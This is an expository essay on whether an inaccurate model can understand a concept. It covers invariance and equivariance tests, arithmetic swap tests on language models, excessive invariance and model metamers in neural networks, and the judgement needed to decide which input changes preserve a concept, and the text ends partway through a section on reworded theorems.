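# Whether an inaccurate model can understand a concept, and what invariance tests establish

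## The question and the terms it uses

An invariance test checks whether a computer model gives the same answer when a question is changed in a way that should not affect the answer. Researchers use these tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on many other programs that learn from examples. Because the test compares the model's answers only with each other, a model can pass while getting both wrong. It is an open question whether such a model can understand the concept it gets wrong.

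A model that adds two whole numbers might get many sums wrong but always give the same answer for A + B as for B + A. Its answers would then satisfy commutativity, the law that order makes no difference in addition. One could say that the model understands addition badly, or that it does not understand addition at all and the matching answers are a by-product of something else.

A close parallel is the pupil described in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), who wrote 1345 for 328 + 917 instead of 1245. The pupil adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds the carried 1 to 2 + 1 and correctly writes 4. But the pupil also adds the carried 1 to 3 + 9 and gets 13. A child who counts carries on the fingers might do this by forgetting to fold the finger back. The faulty rule must also give 1345 for 917 + 328, because swapping the numbers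 doesn't change any column total. The rule gets two of the five sums in the sample of the pupil's work right.

### The terms

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. The pupil's rule has an accuracy of two in five on that sheet. Language models have had trouble with long sums too. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models that were current in 2025 a hundred random sums at every length from one digit to 100, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit matched. Most of the models already made errors at 20 digits. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, because it usually worked out the sum with a short program.

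Invariance means giving the same answer to inputs that differ only in ways irrelevant to the concept, such as the order of two numbers being added. A model's flip rate is the share of equivalent pairs on which its answer changes, so a perfectly invariant model has a flip rate of zero. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced invariance tests for language programs, borrowing the idea from software engineering. Two programs judged whether pairs of questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, and both were right about 91 per cent of the time. One test, much like swapping the numbers in addition, reversed the order of the questions and checked whether the verdict changed, which did not require knowing the right verdict. It changed on 4.4 per cent of pairs for one program and 2.2 per cent for the other.

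A model that answered 12 to every sum would also have a flip rate of zero. It would lack sensitivity, which means changing the answer when the input changes in a way that matters to the concept. Equivariance is stricter because the answer has to change in the matching way. For example, adding 1 to A should add 1 to the total. Which changes matter depends on the concept. In subtraction, order matters. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, found that on problems such as 4 − 7 many language models gave a number of the right size but left off the minus sign. This makes the answer 3, the same as for 7 − 4, when it should be −3.

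Those models may have lacked the idea of a negative number, or they may only have failed to write the sign. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence in a way that fits machines, as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. One of the subtracting models, OLMo-2-13B, got 3.7 per cent of the problems with negative answers right, but 95.6 per cent if the grader ignored the sign. The version with further training in following instructions scored 99.5 per cent. That training may have taught the model something new rather than revealed a competence it already had, because Jobanputra and colleagues found subtractions of this kind in the training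 data. The case for hidden competence is better for three other models, where a simple classifier could read the correct sign from the model's internal activity at least 99 per cent of the time.

A model can perform better or worse on a test than its understanding of the concept would suggest. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to solve grid puzzles and state the rule behind each one. OpenAI's o3 solved 77 per cent of the puzzles when it received them as text and under 6 per cent as images. The models often solved text puzzles with a rule that missed the intended idea, but they also stated the intended rule for a fair number of image puzzles that they failed to solve.

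A model's mechanism is the internal parts, and the interactions between them, that produce its answer. Models with the same performance can have different mechanisms. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a giant table of memorised sums with a general procedure for adding. The table cannot answer a sum it does not contain. The general procedure would count as competence at addition, in their view, even if no human adds that way. Invariance can also come from a mechanism that does not add. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) reports small models that learned commutativity without relying on numerical calculation.

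Scope is the range of inputs and conditions that a claim about a model covers. An accuracy figure means little without a stated scope. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, discuss "quus", an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Quus agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. A model that computed quus would score 100 per cent on addition with numbers below 57, but about 32 per cent on all pairs from 0 to 99 (3,249 out of 10,000). It would pass the swap test on every pair, however large the numbers, because the order of the numbers doesn't affect the result of quus, so the swap test cannot distinguish quus from addition.

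A certificate is a guarantee, by proof or by statistical bound, that a stated property holds over a stated range of inputs. If the adding model always gives the same response to the same input, a tester could certify the swap property for numbers below 1,000 by trying all 499,500 pairs of different numbers in both orders. Sampling requires fewer trials but gives a weaker guarantee. If 1,000 random pairs produce no flips, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the flip rate over that range is below about 0.3 per cent.

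"Understanding" has no agreed definition. It can mean reliable behaviour, grasp of a rule, or the right internal organisation. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell use a version of the first meaning, the ability to apply a concept in varied contexts.

### Four combinations

Accuracy and invariance can combine in four ways.

| | Same answer to A + B and B + A | Different answers to A + B and B + A |
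|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | A calculator gives 1245 for both 328 + 917 and 917 + 328. | A model gets most sums right, but gives 1245 for 328 + 917 and 1235 for 917 + 328. |
| **Inaccurate** | The pupil's carrying rule gives 1345 for both. | A guesser gives 1300 for one and 1100 for the other. |

The puzzle about understanding concerns the pupil's rule, in the bottom-left cell, which has a regularity that addition requires but gets most answers wrong. The model in the top-right cell gets most answers right but lacks that regularity. Someone who judges understanding by the score will favour the model, and someone who judges it by consistency will favour the pupil.

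High accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. A model that got every sum right would pass the swap test. Each flip requires at least one wrong answer, so if a test includes both orders of every pair, a model with 99 per cent accuracy can flip on at most 2 per cent of pairs. Low accuracy does not limit consistency in the same way. A model that always gave the true total plus one would fall in the bottom-left cell, with an accuracy of zero and a flip rate of zero.

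Some real models fall in the top-right cell. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found otherwise accurate language models that got A + B right but B + A wrong. Models have more chances to be inconsistent when each question has several versions. In *FormInv* (2026), a test with about six wordings of each mathematical theorem, one model was 86 per cent accurate but answered only half of the theorems consistently. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since one error in six makes the whole theorem count as inconsistent. But even on theorems that every model in the test could answer correctly, rewording flipped between 5 and 42 per cent of answers.

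Random slips tend to put a model in the bottom-right cell. Bie and colleagues found that many carrying errors looked like independent accidents. They occurred in borderline columns, where the digits add up to 9 or 10 and the model carries when it should not, or fails to carry when it should. If each such column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them has no such errors with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When these errors occur independently in A + B and B + A, the two answers will usually disagree if either is wrong. So a model in the bottom-left cell must have a regular fault. The fault may be in the rule, as with the pupil, or in a later step, as when a model has the right number but drops its minus sign.

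### Three separate questions

Arguments about such a model often conflate three questions. One is whether the model has the property the test is for. For the adding model, the question is whether it gives the same answer to A + B and B + A over some stated scope, which can be determined by running the model or analysing how it works.

Swapping more numbers will not settle whether that property shows understanding. That requires an argument connecting the property to the concept. For people, such an argument is usually easy to supply. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a few exam questions can stand in for the many that could be asked, because examiners choose questions that people cannot answer well without understanding. A model may go wrong in different ways from people, so anyone who applies the same inference to models has to defend it separately. A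 definition can also hide the need for this argument. Yan and colleagues define "true grasp" as keeping up performance and respecting mathematical properties under new conditions, and on that definition a model that breaks commutativity fails to grasp addition. Someone with another definition could accept all their measurements and reject the conclusion.

A further question is whether anyone can certify the swap property or the understanding. The brute-force check certifies the swap property only for numbers below 1,000, and it doesn't certify understanding. Even if the model treated both orders alike for every pair of numbers, no finite list of trials would prove it, although a proof about the model's workings might. Certifying understanding is harder still, because someone would first have to say which property, over which range, amounts to understanding addition.

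Whether an inaccurate model can understand a concept matters because its errors may be slips or signs that it lacks the concept, and the two call for different remedies and different degrees of trust. Brown and colleagues came across a boy who, when a column needed a carry, wrote down the carried digit and forgot the other one. For much of the school year, his teacher believed that his arithmetic was random. He correctly worked out that one word problem called for 2975 + 1828, but wrote 3191 as the sum. The teacher saw only the answer and assumed that he had trouble with word problems as well. Extra practice with word problems would not have corrected his mistake. *ConceptKT* (2026), a dataset of students' errors in mathematics, draws the same distinction. It classifies using the wrong operation or lacking a necessary concept as conceptual deficiency, and miscalculations, unfinished answers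 and missing digits as carelessness. If a model has the concept and slips, a calculator or a check on the output may be enough, and its user has some reason to trust how it sets up a problem. If the concept is missing, a calculator corrects the sums, but the model is still liable to add when it should subtract. Such a model needs retraining, and until then its user has little reason to trust it on any kind of problem that nobody has tested.

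## What follows from an invariance, and what does not

To call a model invariant, a tester has to name the changes to the input that should not affect its answer. For the adding model, the change is swapping the two numbers. For an image classifier, which names the object in a picture, they might be small rotations or differences in brightness. In symbols, a function f is invariant under a set of changes T if f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every change t in T.

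The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs reachable from it by making or undoing these changes, in any number of steps. If the only change is swapping the two numbers, the orbit of (3, 5) contains (3, 5) and (5, 3), and the orbit of (4, 4) contains only (4, 4). Each input belongs to exactly one orbit.

A function is invariant exactly when its answer depends only on the orbit of its input. To prove this, suppose first that f is invariant and y is in the orbit of x. Then a chain of changes leads from x to y, and none of them alters the answer, so f(x) = f(y). Suppose instead that the answer depends only on the orbit. A change t moves x to t(x), which is in the same orbit, so the answer stays the same.

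A model can be invariant and still give the wrong answer for every orbit. It can also give different orbits the same answer, so a model that answered 12 to every sum would never flip.

### Four adding machines

Addition modulo 10 keeps only the last digit of a sum, so 7 + 8 gives 5. There are only 100 ordered pairs of digits, so every case can be checked. Swapping the digits groups these pairs into 55 orbits, 45 with two pairs each and ten with a double such as (4, 4) on its own. A commutative machine must give the same answer for every pair in an orbit, but that answer can be any of the ten digits. There are therefore 10<sup>55</sup> commutative machines, and only one of them adds correctly. Their accuracy can be any whole percentage from 0 to 100, and it averages 10 per cent, the same as random guessing.

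The table compares four commutative machines. Going up by 1 takes 9 round to 0.

| Machine's answer (last digit only) | Accuracy | Same answer for (a, b) and (b, a)? | Goes up by 1 when a goes up by 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 every time | 10% | Always | Never |
| a + b + 1 | 0% | Always | Always |
| a × b | 4% | Always | Only when b = 1 |
| a + b | 100% | Always | Always |

The machine that always gives 0 is right for the ten pairs whose sum ends in 0, such as 3 + 7. The multiplying machine is right for four pairs: (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 8) and (8, 4). The constant machine is therefore the most accurate of the three faulty machines, even though its answer does not depend on its inputs, and a + b + 1 is the least accurate. Yet a + b + 1, like addition, gives two pairs the same answer exactly when their sums end in the same digit. A tester who looked only at which pairs get matching answers could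 not tell it from a correct adder, but could easily tell the multiplying machine from one, since that machine gives 0 for 27 of the pairs.

Equivariance rules out many more machines than the swap test does. Suppose that f(a + 1, b) = f(a, b) + 1 and f(a, b + 1) = f(a, b) + 1 for all digits. Getting from (0, 0) to (a, b) takes a steps on the first number and b steps on the second, and each step adds 1 to the answer. So f(a, b) = a + b + c, where c is the machine's answer for 0 + 0. Only ten machines satisfy both relations, one for each value of c. All ten are commutative, so the swap test can't rule out any of them. The machine with c = 0 is always right, and the other nine are always wrong. Requiring a single known answer, f(0, 0) = 0, leaves only addition.

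The same relations distinguish quus from addition, which the swap test could not do, provided the tester tries large enough numbers. Once either number reaches 57, adding 1 to the other leaves the answer at 5, which breaks the relation.

A rich enough set of relations can fix a concept, but one relation rarely does. This also holds outside whole-number arithmetic. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) describes families of functions by the operations that leave them unchanged. If the value of a continuous function at every point is the average of its values at equal distances on either side, the function must be a straight line. That relation leaves the line's slope and height open, but two known values fix both. Most concepts lack relations this powerful. For example, nobody has written down a set of relations that only the concept of a dog satisfies.

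If any of the inaccurate machines has a claim to understand addition, it is the one that computes a + b + 1, because its output changes by the right amount whenever its inputs change, and subtracting 1 would make all its answers right. Its commutativity adds little to that claim, since the constant machine and the multiplying machine are also commutative.

### Invariance by design

A network can be commutative before it has learned anything. *Deep Sets* (2017) describes a design that converts each input into a list of numbers, adds the lists, and processes only the total. Since the total is the same in either order, the answer must be too. An untrained network of this kind, with random internal settings, would pass the swap test on every pair of digits and get about one sum in ten right by luck. If it added the raw digits, it would also give the same answer for (3, 5) and (2, 6), because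 both total 8. Addition has this regularity too, but the network would not have learned which answer belongs to any total.

According to the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), when the inputs come from a countable collection, a function ignores their order if and only if it can be written in the design's form, ρ(Σφ(x)). Here φ converts each input, Σ adds the results, and ρ turns the total into an answer. This is the orbit theorem in another form, because the total can serve as a label for the orbit. For two digits, φ(d) = 3<sup>d</sup> works. The pair (3, 5) gives 27 + 243 = 270, and the only other pair that gives 270 is (5, 3). Then ρ can be any table that assigns an answer to each total, whether the answers are right or wrong.

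For such a network, passing the swap test is evidence about its designer's choices. An ordinary language model, by contrast, tracks each word's position and lets each word draw only on the words before it, so swapping A and B changes the computation. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of attempts to replace specialised networks with language models, notes that Egressy and Stühmer could prove that a language model respects reordering only after replacing both features. If an ordinary language model does give matching answers to A + B and B + A, it probably learned to do so in training, but it may not have learned addition.

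A language model can also write out a rule that its own computation breaks. Rezaee distinguishes describing a structural property from computing it, and cites an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues as an example. They gave a model the same questions about the same graphs (sets of points joined by lines) and varied only how the text described each graph. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Asking a model whether order matters in addition is therefore a poor way to find out whether swapping the numbers changes its answer.

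Built-in invariance has a practical advantage. In controlled experiments, Barbiero and colleagues found that the regularities they built into a network's structure held for every input. When they only penalised violations during training, the regularities held approximately, and only on inputs like the training examples.

### Networks that ignore too much

The machine that always gives 0 is an extreme case of a fault that real networks have. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that a network's output can stay the same when its input changes in a way that matters to the task. Most earlier research on fooling image classifiers had looked at the opposite fault, in which a change too small for people to notice alters the output.

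Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that they could run backwards. It converted each picture into a long list of numbers without losing any information, but only 1,000 of those numbers, one for each category of object, determined its answer. They combined these 1,000 numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to get a new picture. The new picture looked like the second one, yet the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The classifier's error rate was 29.5 per cent, close to the 28.7 per cent of VGG19, a standard network of the time. A similar attack worked on ResNet152, a standard network that cannot run backwards.

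On an artificial task with 100 dimensions, a network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. It scored 100 per cent, but Jacobsen and colleagues could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. Its accuracy didn't reveal this because none of the test points fell where it went wrong. The researchers attribute much of the failure to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label. Once the network has enough of those, using others doesn't improve its score on that objective.

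Making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can make it more likely to ignore changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined classifiers that other researchers had made robust, meaning small changes to the pixels should not alter the answer. The classifiers read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. One came with a proof that for at least 87 per cent of the test images, its answer was right and would stay the same even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

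Changes of that size can turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 images automatically, by finding the most similar image of a different digit and moving the original towards it. One of them also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and normal digits. On the automatically altered images, the certified classifier gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its labels matched the people's only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade ones they matched 12 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

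The proof was correct, but it was wrong to assume that any change within the limit preserves the digit. Certificates obtained by smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input, depend on a similar assumption. An undefended network agreed with people on 51 per cent of the automatically generated images that they had relabelled, while five robust classifiers agreed on 8 to 27 per cent, although the changes exceeded what some of the five were built to withstand. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to resist larger and larger changes, the more robust networks agreed with people less often.

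A classifier can be invariant to such changes and still score well on ordinary test images, because MNIST digits are centred and tidy enough for crude features to work well. For example, the number of pixels above half brightness has very little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but it is a fairly good sign that an MNIST digit is one. That number can also stay the same when the pixels change a lot.

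In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for everything a network ignores, without guessing in advance what that might be. They ran a natural picture through a network and recorded the activity at one stage. Then they gradually adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. They called the result a model metamer, after colour metamers, which are mixtures of light that differ physically but look identical to people. All later stages of the network respond to the metamer as they do to the original, so the network puts both in the same category.

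People usually could not recognise metamers from the last stages of standard image networks. When they chose among 16 categories, their success was close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. The same happened with two speech-recognition networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise. Metamers from networks trained without category labels were no easier to recognise. Training on images designed to fool the network made its metamers easier to recognise, but they remained much harder to recognise than natural pictures.

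The problem with the networks' metamers is that people would not put them in the same category. Having metamers is not a fault in itself, since people have them too. Feather and colleagues treat recognisable metamers as a necessary condition for reproducing human invariances, so a network that met it might still lack some of them. They also found that people could recognise a network's metamers more easily when other networks could. This suggests that many of each network's invariances are peculiar to it and not required by the task.

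The networks in these studies date from about 2012 to 2023, but later work has found the same problem. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that metamers from the late layers of single networks are still unrecognisable. Metamers built to satisfy several networks at once are easier to recognise, as expected if each network has its own quirks.

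Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, found extreme invariance in several classic networks that process graphs, and changes to the networks' design and training only partly reduced it. The comparison with people is weaker here because nobody can recognise a large graph at a glance, so they used numerical similarity scores instead. They also explain why some invariance is unavoidable. If a stage receives d numbers and its output responds to only r independent directions of change, the input can move slightly in d − r directions with almost no effect on the output. A stage that reduces 100 numbers to 10 must therefore ignore at least 90 directions, and it matters for a concept whether those are the right directions to ignore.

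In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered a picture step by step, along directions taken from a network, until people noticed a difference. People were worse at noticing changes to features from the network's early stages than to features from its late stages, so they concluded that the network matches human vision less well at the early stages. Feather and colleagues had found the worse match at the late stages. The two results need not conflict, because Feather and colleagues asked which category an image belonged to, while Kamao and colleagues asked whether two images looked different. Someone can see that two photographs differ and still recognize a dog in both.

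### Testing for both properties

Software engineers have long had to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. In metamorphic testing, they check relations between outputs. A program that computes sines should give the same result for 30° and 150°, because sin(x) = sin(180° − x). Other relations, such as f(a + 1, b) = f(a, b) + 1, require the output to change in a particular way. If a relation fails, at least one output is wrong. But wrong outputs can also satisfy a relation, as they would if a program returned 0 for the sine of every angle.

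CheckList, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, combines invariance tests with directional tests and simple cases with known answers. For a program that judges whether a message about an airline is positive or negative, an invariance test might replace one city with another and require the verdict to stay the same. A directional test might add an insult and require the verdict not to become more positive. This is weaker than the add-one relation, because it restricts which way the answer may move but not how far. The simple cases serve the same purpose as f(0, 0) = 0 for the adding machines.

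Contrast sets test sensitivity more directly. Someone who knows the task slightly changes an existing test item, usually so that the right answer changes, and checks whether the model's answer changes with it. "The film was a triumph" might become "The film was anything but a triumph". A model that relies on the word "triumph" will call both reviews positive. The constant adding machine would fail any such test.

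Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, used closely matched pairs in a similar way. They drew simple images in 18 classes, each with its own combination of layout, shape and type of edge, and gave the classes invented names such as "dax" and "blick". By holding the size and position of the shapes fixed, they could change one property at a time and see whether a network's label changed with it. The networks did well on this test, but Lovering and Pavlick regard passing it and their other tests as necessary, not sufficient, for having a concept. They also warn against reading too much into a failure, since a person who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. When they asked people to label the images, the majority's choice was correct only 63 per cent of the time, and the errors often arose because a clean edge was hard to tell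 from a fuzzy one.

A model can be nearly invariant to rewording and still be poor at detecting changes in meaning. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested nine models that score how well a caption fits a picture. Lee took human captions for 40,000 photographs and made two kinds of edits. Some kept the meaning, for example by adding "a photo of", and others made the caption wrong by changing an object, a colour or a number. For one version of OpenCLIP, rewording moved the score by 0.010 on average, and the true caption scored higher than the false one 90.8 per cent of the time. For the largest SigLIP model, rewording moved the score by a similar amount, 0.013, but the true caption scored higher only 53.8 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

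A tester who had only reworded the captions would have seen little difference between the two. The SigLIP result calls for some caution, because SigLIP models recognise objects well in other tests but performed near chance here when the edit swapped one object for another. Lee suggests that the models' training objectives explain the gap, but a problem with the test's set-up is also possible. Even the OpenCLIP model preferred the true caption only 76 per cent of the time when the number was wrong, compared with 96 per cent when the object was wrong. A tester would therefore have to check sensitivity separately for each concept. Researchers who study models that give driving directions make a similar pair of checks, which they call compression and distinction.

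### Who decides which changes preserve a concept

Each of these tests depends on someone's judgement about which changes matter. The same is true of *The Standard Interpretable Model*, a recent attempt to build invariance into the definition of an interpretable model, meaning one whose workings a person can follow. The second of its three conditions is that a change that doesn't affect any of the relevant concepts must not affect the output. Suppose a model identifies apples by whether they are small and round. An apple turned upside down is still small and round, so the model should still call it an apple.

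Under this condition, all inputs with the same concept scores form one orbit. The orbit theorem then implies that the output can depend on the input only through those scores, and Barbiero and colleagues derive a network design with this structure. This structure makes the model easier to follow, because nothing outside the listed concepts can affect the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. A model that called every small, round thing a banana would satisfy the condition, as would a model that called everything a banana.

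The condition can also produce excessive invariance if the list of concepts is incomplete. Barbiero and colleagues trained a small language model that had to predict each word from 623 concepts alone. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. They recovered most of the lost performance by adding a channel for information that the concepts left out. Without that channel, the model was invariant to differences that mattered to the next word but were not covered by the listed concepts.

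Another of their conditions, sensitivity, requires the model's score for redness to go up when a person thinks that a change makes an object redder. Barbiero and colleagues tested this by tinting an image with more and more red and asking two models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, which of two versions was redder. Sometimes the verdict depended on which version was on the left, which is a failed swap test for a concept much simpler than addition. They then matched Moondream2's internal representation of each image to the nearest in a series of examples sorted by redness, and this put the test images in perfect order. The representations contained the information needed to compare the images, so the errors probably arose when the model turned that information into a verdict.

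In this theory, the person or group who has to understand the model decides which concepts count. Barbiero and colleagues call them the target entity and say that different choices lead to different theories of interpretability, much as different postulates lead to different geometries. After that choice, whether a model meets the conditions is a matter of fact. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), defines a model as interpretable to a user if the two reach matching conclusions from every input. Checking every input is infeasible, since there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels. A shared set of concepts makes the check manageable, provided that the concepts have the same meaning for the user and the model.

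Letting the user decide works well when the concept has agreed rules, such as that order doesn't matter in addition. With pictures and language, whether a change matters depends on the purpose. Turning an image upside down leaves an apple an apple but makes a 6 a 9. Rewriting "not bad" as "good" makes no difference to someone sorting reviews into positive and negative, but it might to someone predicting star ratings. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, list this among the reasons why an ideal measure of invariance is almost impossible. Their definition compares inputs that are "largely similar" apart from one feature, and they concede that the phrase is imprecise and subjective.

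Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple formula can remove the need for judgement. If someone had a measure of similarity on which any two images of the same digit were closer than two images of different digits, they could label any new image correctly by finding the most similar labelled example. So constructing such a measure is at least as hard as recognising the digits perfectly. In practice, testers rely on changes they are confident should not affect the answer, such as swapping two numbers or rotating a picture by a few degrees. A model can pass all of those tests and still go wrong on less obvious changes, where knowing whether the answer should stay the same requires understanding the concept.

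## Measuring invariance in a model that makes mistakes

Random errors can make a model answer A + B and B + A differently even if order has no effect on how it adds, so a count of mismatched answers is partly a count of errors. If the model gets any given sum right with probability p, independently for each order, then it gets only the first order right with probability p(1 − p), and only the second with the same probability. On average, exactly one of the two answers is therefore right in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs.

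| Accuracy (p) | Both orders right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 7.5% | 0.6% | 13.9% | 85.6% |

The share of pairs with exactly one right answer rises from 2 to 50 per cent and then drops to 14 per cent, although order makes no difference to any of the three models. A tester who used this share to measure inconsistency would judge the worst adder much more consistent than the middling one.

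A single model can cover much of this range. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, got 99.6 per cent of two-digit sums right, 79 per cent of nine-digit sums and 51.5 per cent of 19-digit sums. By the formula, only one of the two orders would be right in 0.8, 33 and 50 per cent of pairs respectively. An average over all lengths would hide these differences. Liao (2024) makes the same point about image classifiers in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, since a classifier may handle rotations of less than ten degrees but fail on larger ones.

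The formula is only a starting point, because real errors are seldom independent. If some sums are harder than others, the two orders tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the share of mismatched pairs by twice the variance of p across the sums. In the extreme case, a model that always gets the same half of the sums right and the other half wrong has an accuracy of 50 per cent and no mismatched pairs.

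### The swap test on language models

Yan and colleagues gave language models 100,000 additions of two whole numbers, some of them 20 digits long. They argue that a model that truly understands addition should give the same answer in either order, do no better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, and do equally well when arbitrary symbols replace the digits. By their summary, 12 leading models scored between 73.8 and 99.8 per cent on ordinary digits but 7.5 per cent or less on symbols. Models failed the order test on up to about 20 per cent of pairs, and accuracy often fell at four to six digits and recovered at eight to ten. They conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rules.

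The 7.5 per cent is the symbol score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model on digits, but other models did better on symbols. DeepSeek-V3 got 16 per cent of the symbol sums right, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before answering got 56 per cent. The recovery at longer lengths is hard to see in the detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 79.2 per cent at nine digits and 79.3 per cent at ten.

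Interpretation matters even more for the swap failures. The published counts show how many of 50,000 pairs a model got right as A + B but wrong as B + A. If errors were independent, a model with accuracy p would do this on a fraction p(1 − p) of pairs. The table compares that expected number with the counts for three small models, with randomness in their output set to the minimum.

| Model | Accuracy | Violations counted | Expected from independent errors |
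|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 11,918 | 11,046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 13,324 | 12,278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 7,442 | 7,055 |

The counts are only 5 to 9 per cent higher than expected from a model with these error rates if order had no effect on its accuracy. This comparison is rough, because the accuracies come from runs with more random variation and because the expected counts would be lower if some problems were harder than others. However, the text of the study describes a violation as a right answer in either order and a wrong answer in the other. If the counts follow that definition, the expected counts double, and the models were much more consistent than chance. Under either definition, the counts do not establish that swapping the numbers causes many errors.

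A model can also score well by this method if it is nearly always wrong. With symbols in place of digits, Llama 3 8B got 0.24 per cent of sums right and had 41 violations in 50,000 pairs. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, got 4 per cent right and had 1,122. A model that got every sum wrong would have no violations, whether or not its two answers in each pair matched. The score does not distinguish the machine that computes a + b + 1 from one that produces wrong answers at random.

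The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Newer addition tests have mostly measured only accuracy. For example, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) recorded how often Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet got sums of each length right. These results update the accuracy figures, but they don't show whether a model gives the same wrong answer when the order of the numbers changes.

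### Letters in place of digits

In the symbol test, 1996 + 126 might become dcce + dae, with adaa as the right answer. The prompt supplies the sums of pairs of letters, instructions for carrying, and two worked examples. Someone who had never learned to add could pass by looking up each column, while misreading a letter could make even a person who adds well fail. So the test measures how well a model follows a written procedure in unfamiliar notation, which is related to knowing addition but not the same.

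*Semantic Deception* (2025) splits a similar task into two steps, translating the symbols into ordinary numbers and then adding them. Every prompt uses one of the same five additions and only the dictionary of symbols changes, so the sums cannot be the reason a model does worse with one dictionary than another. Barman and colleagues make the related point that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the numerals and whether it can apply the procedure to them.

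The two versions of Yan and colleagues' test also differ in their prompts, since only the prompt for letters contained rules or examples. When the researchers added some to the prompt for ordinary digits, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the carrying steps fell from 74 per cent to between 38 and 55 per cent. The longer prompt may therefore explain part of the fall with letters, but it cannot be the main cause, because accuracy on those steps was 0.13 per cent with letters.

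Strict marking also exaggerates the fall in accuracy. One wrong column makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that got each column right 86 per cent of the time, independently, would get only 16 per cent of 12-column sums right. DeepSeek-V3 scored 16 per cent, but that doesn't necessarily mean it lacked a method for doing the sums.

Other results in the study suggest that notation matters a great deal. One experiment kept the digits but changed their meanings, so that 0 might stand for 1. Qwen2.5-7B got 1.3 per cent of sums of one to three digits right in this code. With letters, it got 55 per cent in one of the study's tables and 29 per cent in another. The rule of addition is the same in both codes, but familiar digits with the wrong meanings are harder to translate. Training helped only with the notation practised. After practice on sums in digits, the model's accuracy rose from 83 to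 97 per cent on digits and fell from 0.58 per cent to zero on letters. After practice on letters, it scored 31 per cent on letters and zero on digits. A score of zero even on the shortest sums suggests that the trained model may have been answering in the wrong notation.

The symbol test is good evidence that these models' skill was tied to ordinary digits, but weaker evidence that they lacked the rule. A tester could distinguish between these possibilities by separately measuring how well a model translates the letters into digits. If it translated 20 per cent of the problems correctly and added 95 per cent of ordinary sums correctly, translation and addition errors would together account for a score of about 19 per cent on letters.

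### Rewording theorems

Errors also affect consistency measurements in tests that reword questions. *FormInv*, released in May 2026, asked nine models whether differently worded statements of 50 theorems were true. DeepSeek V3 was consistent on 82 per cent of the theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 per cent.

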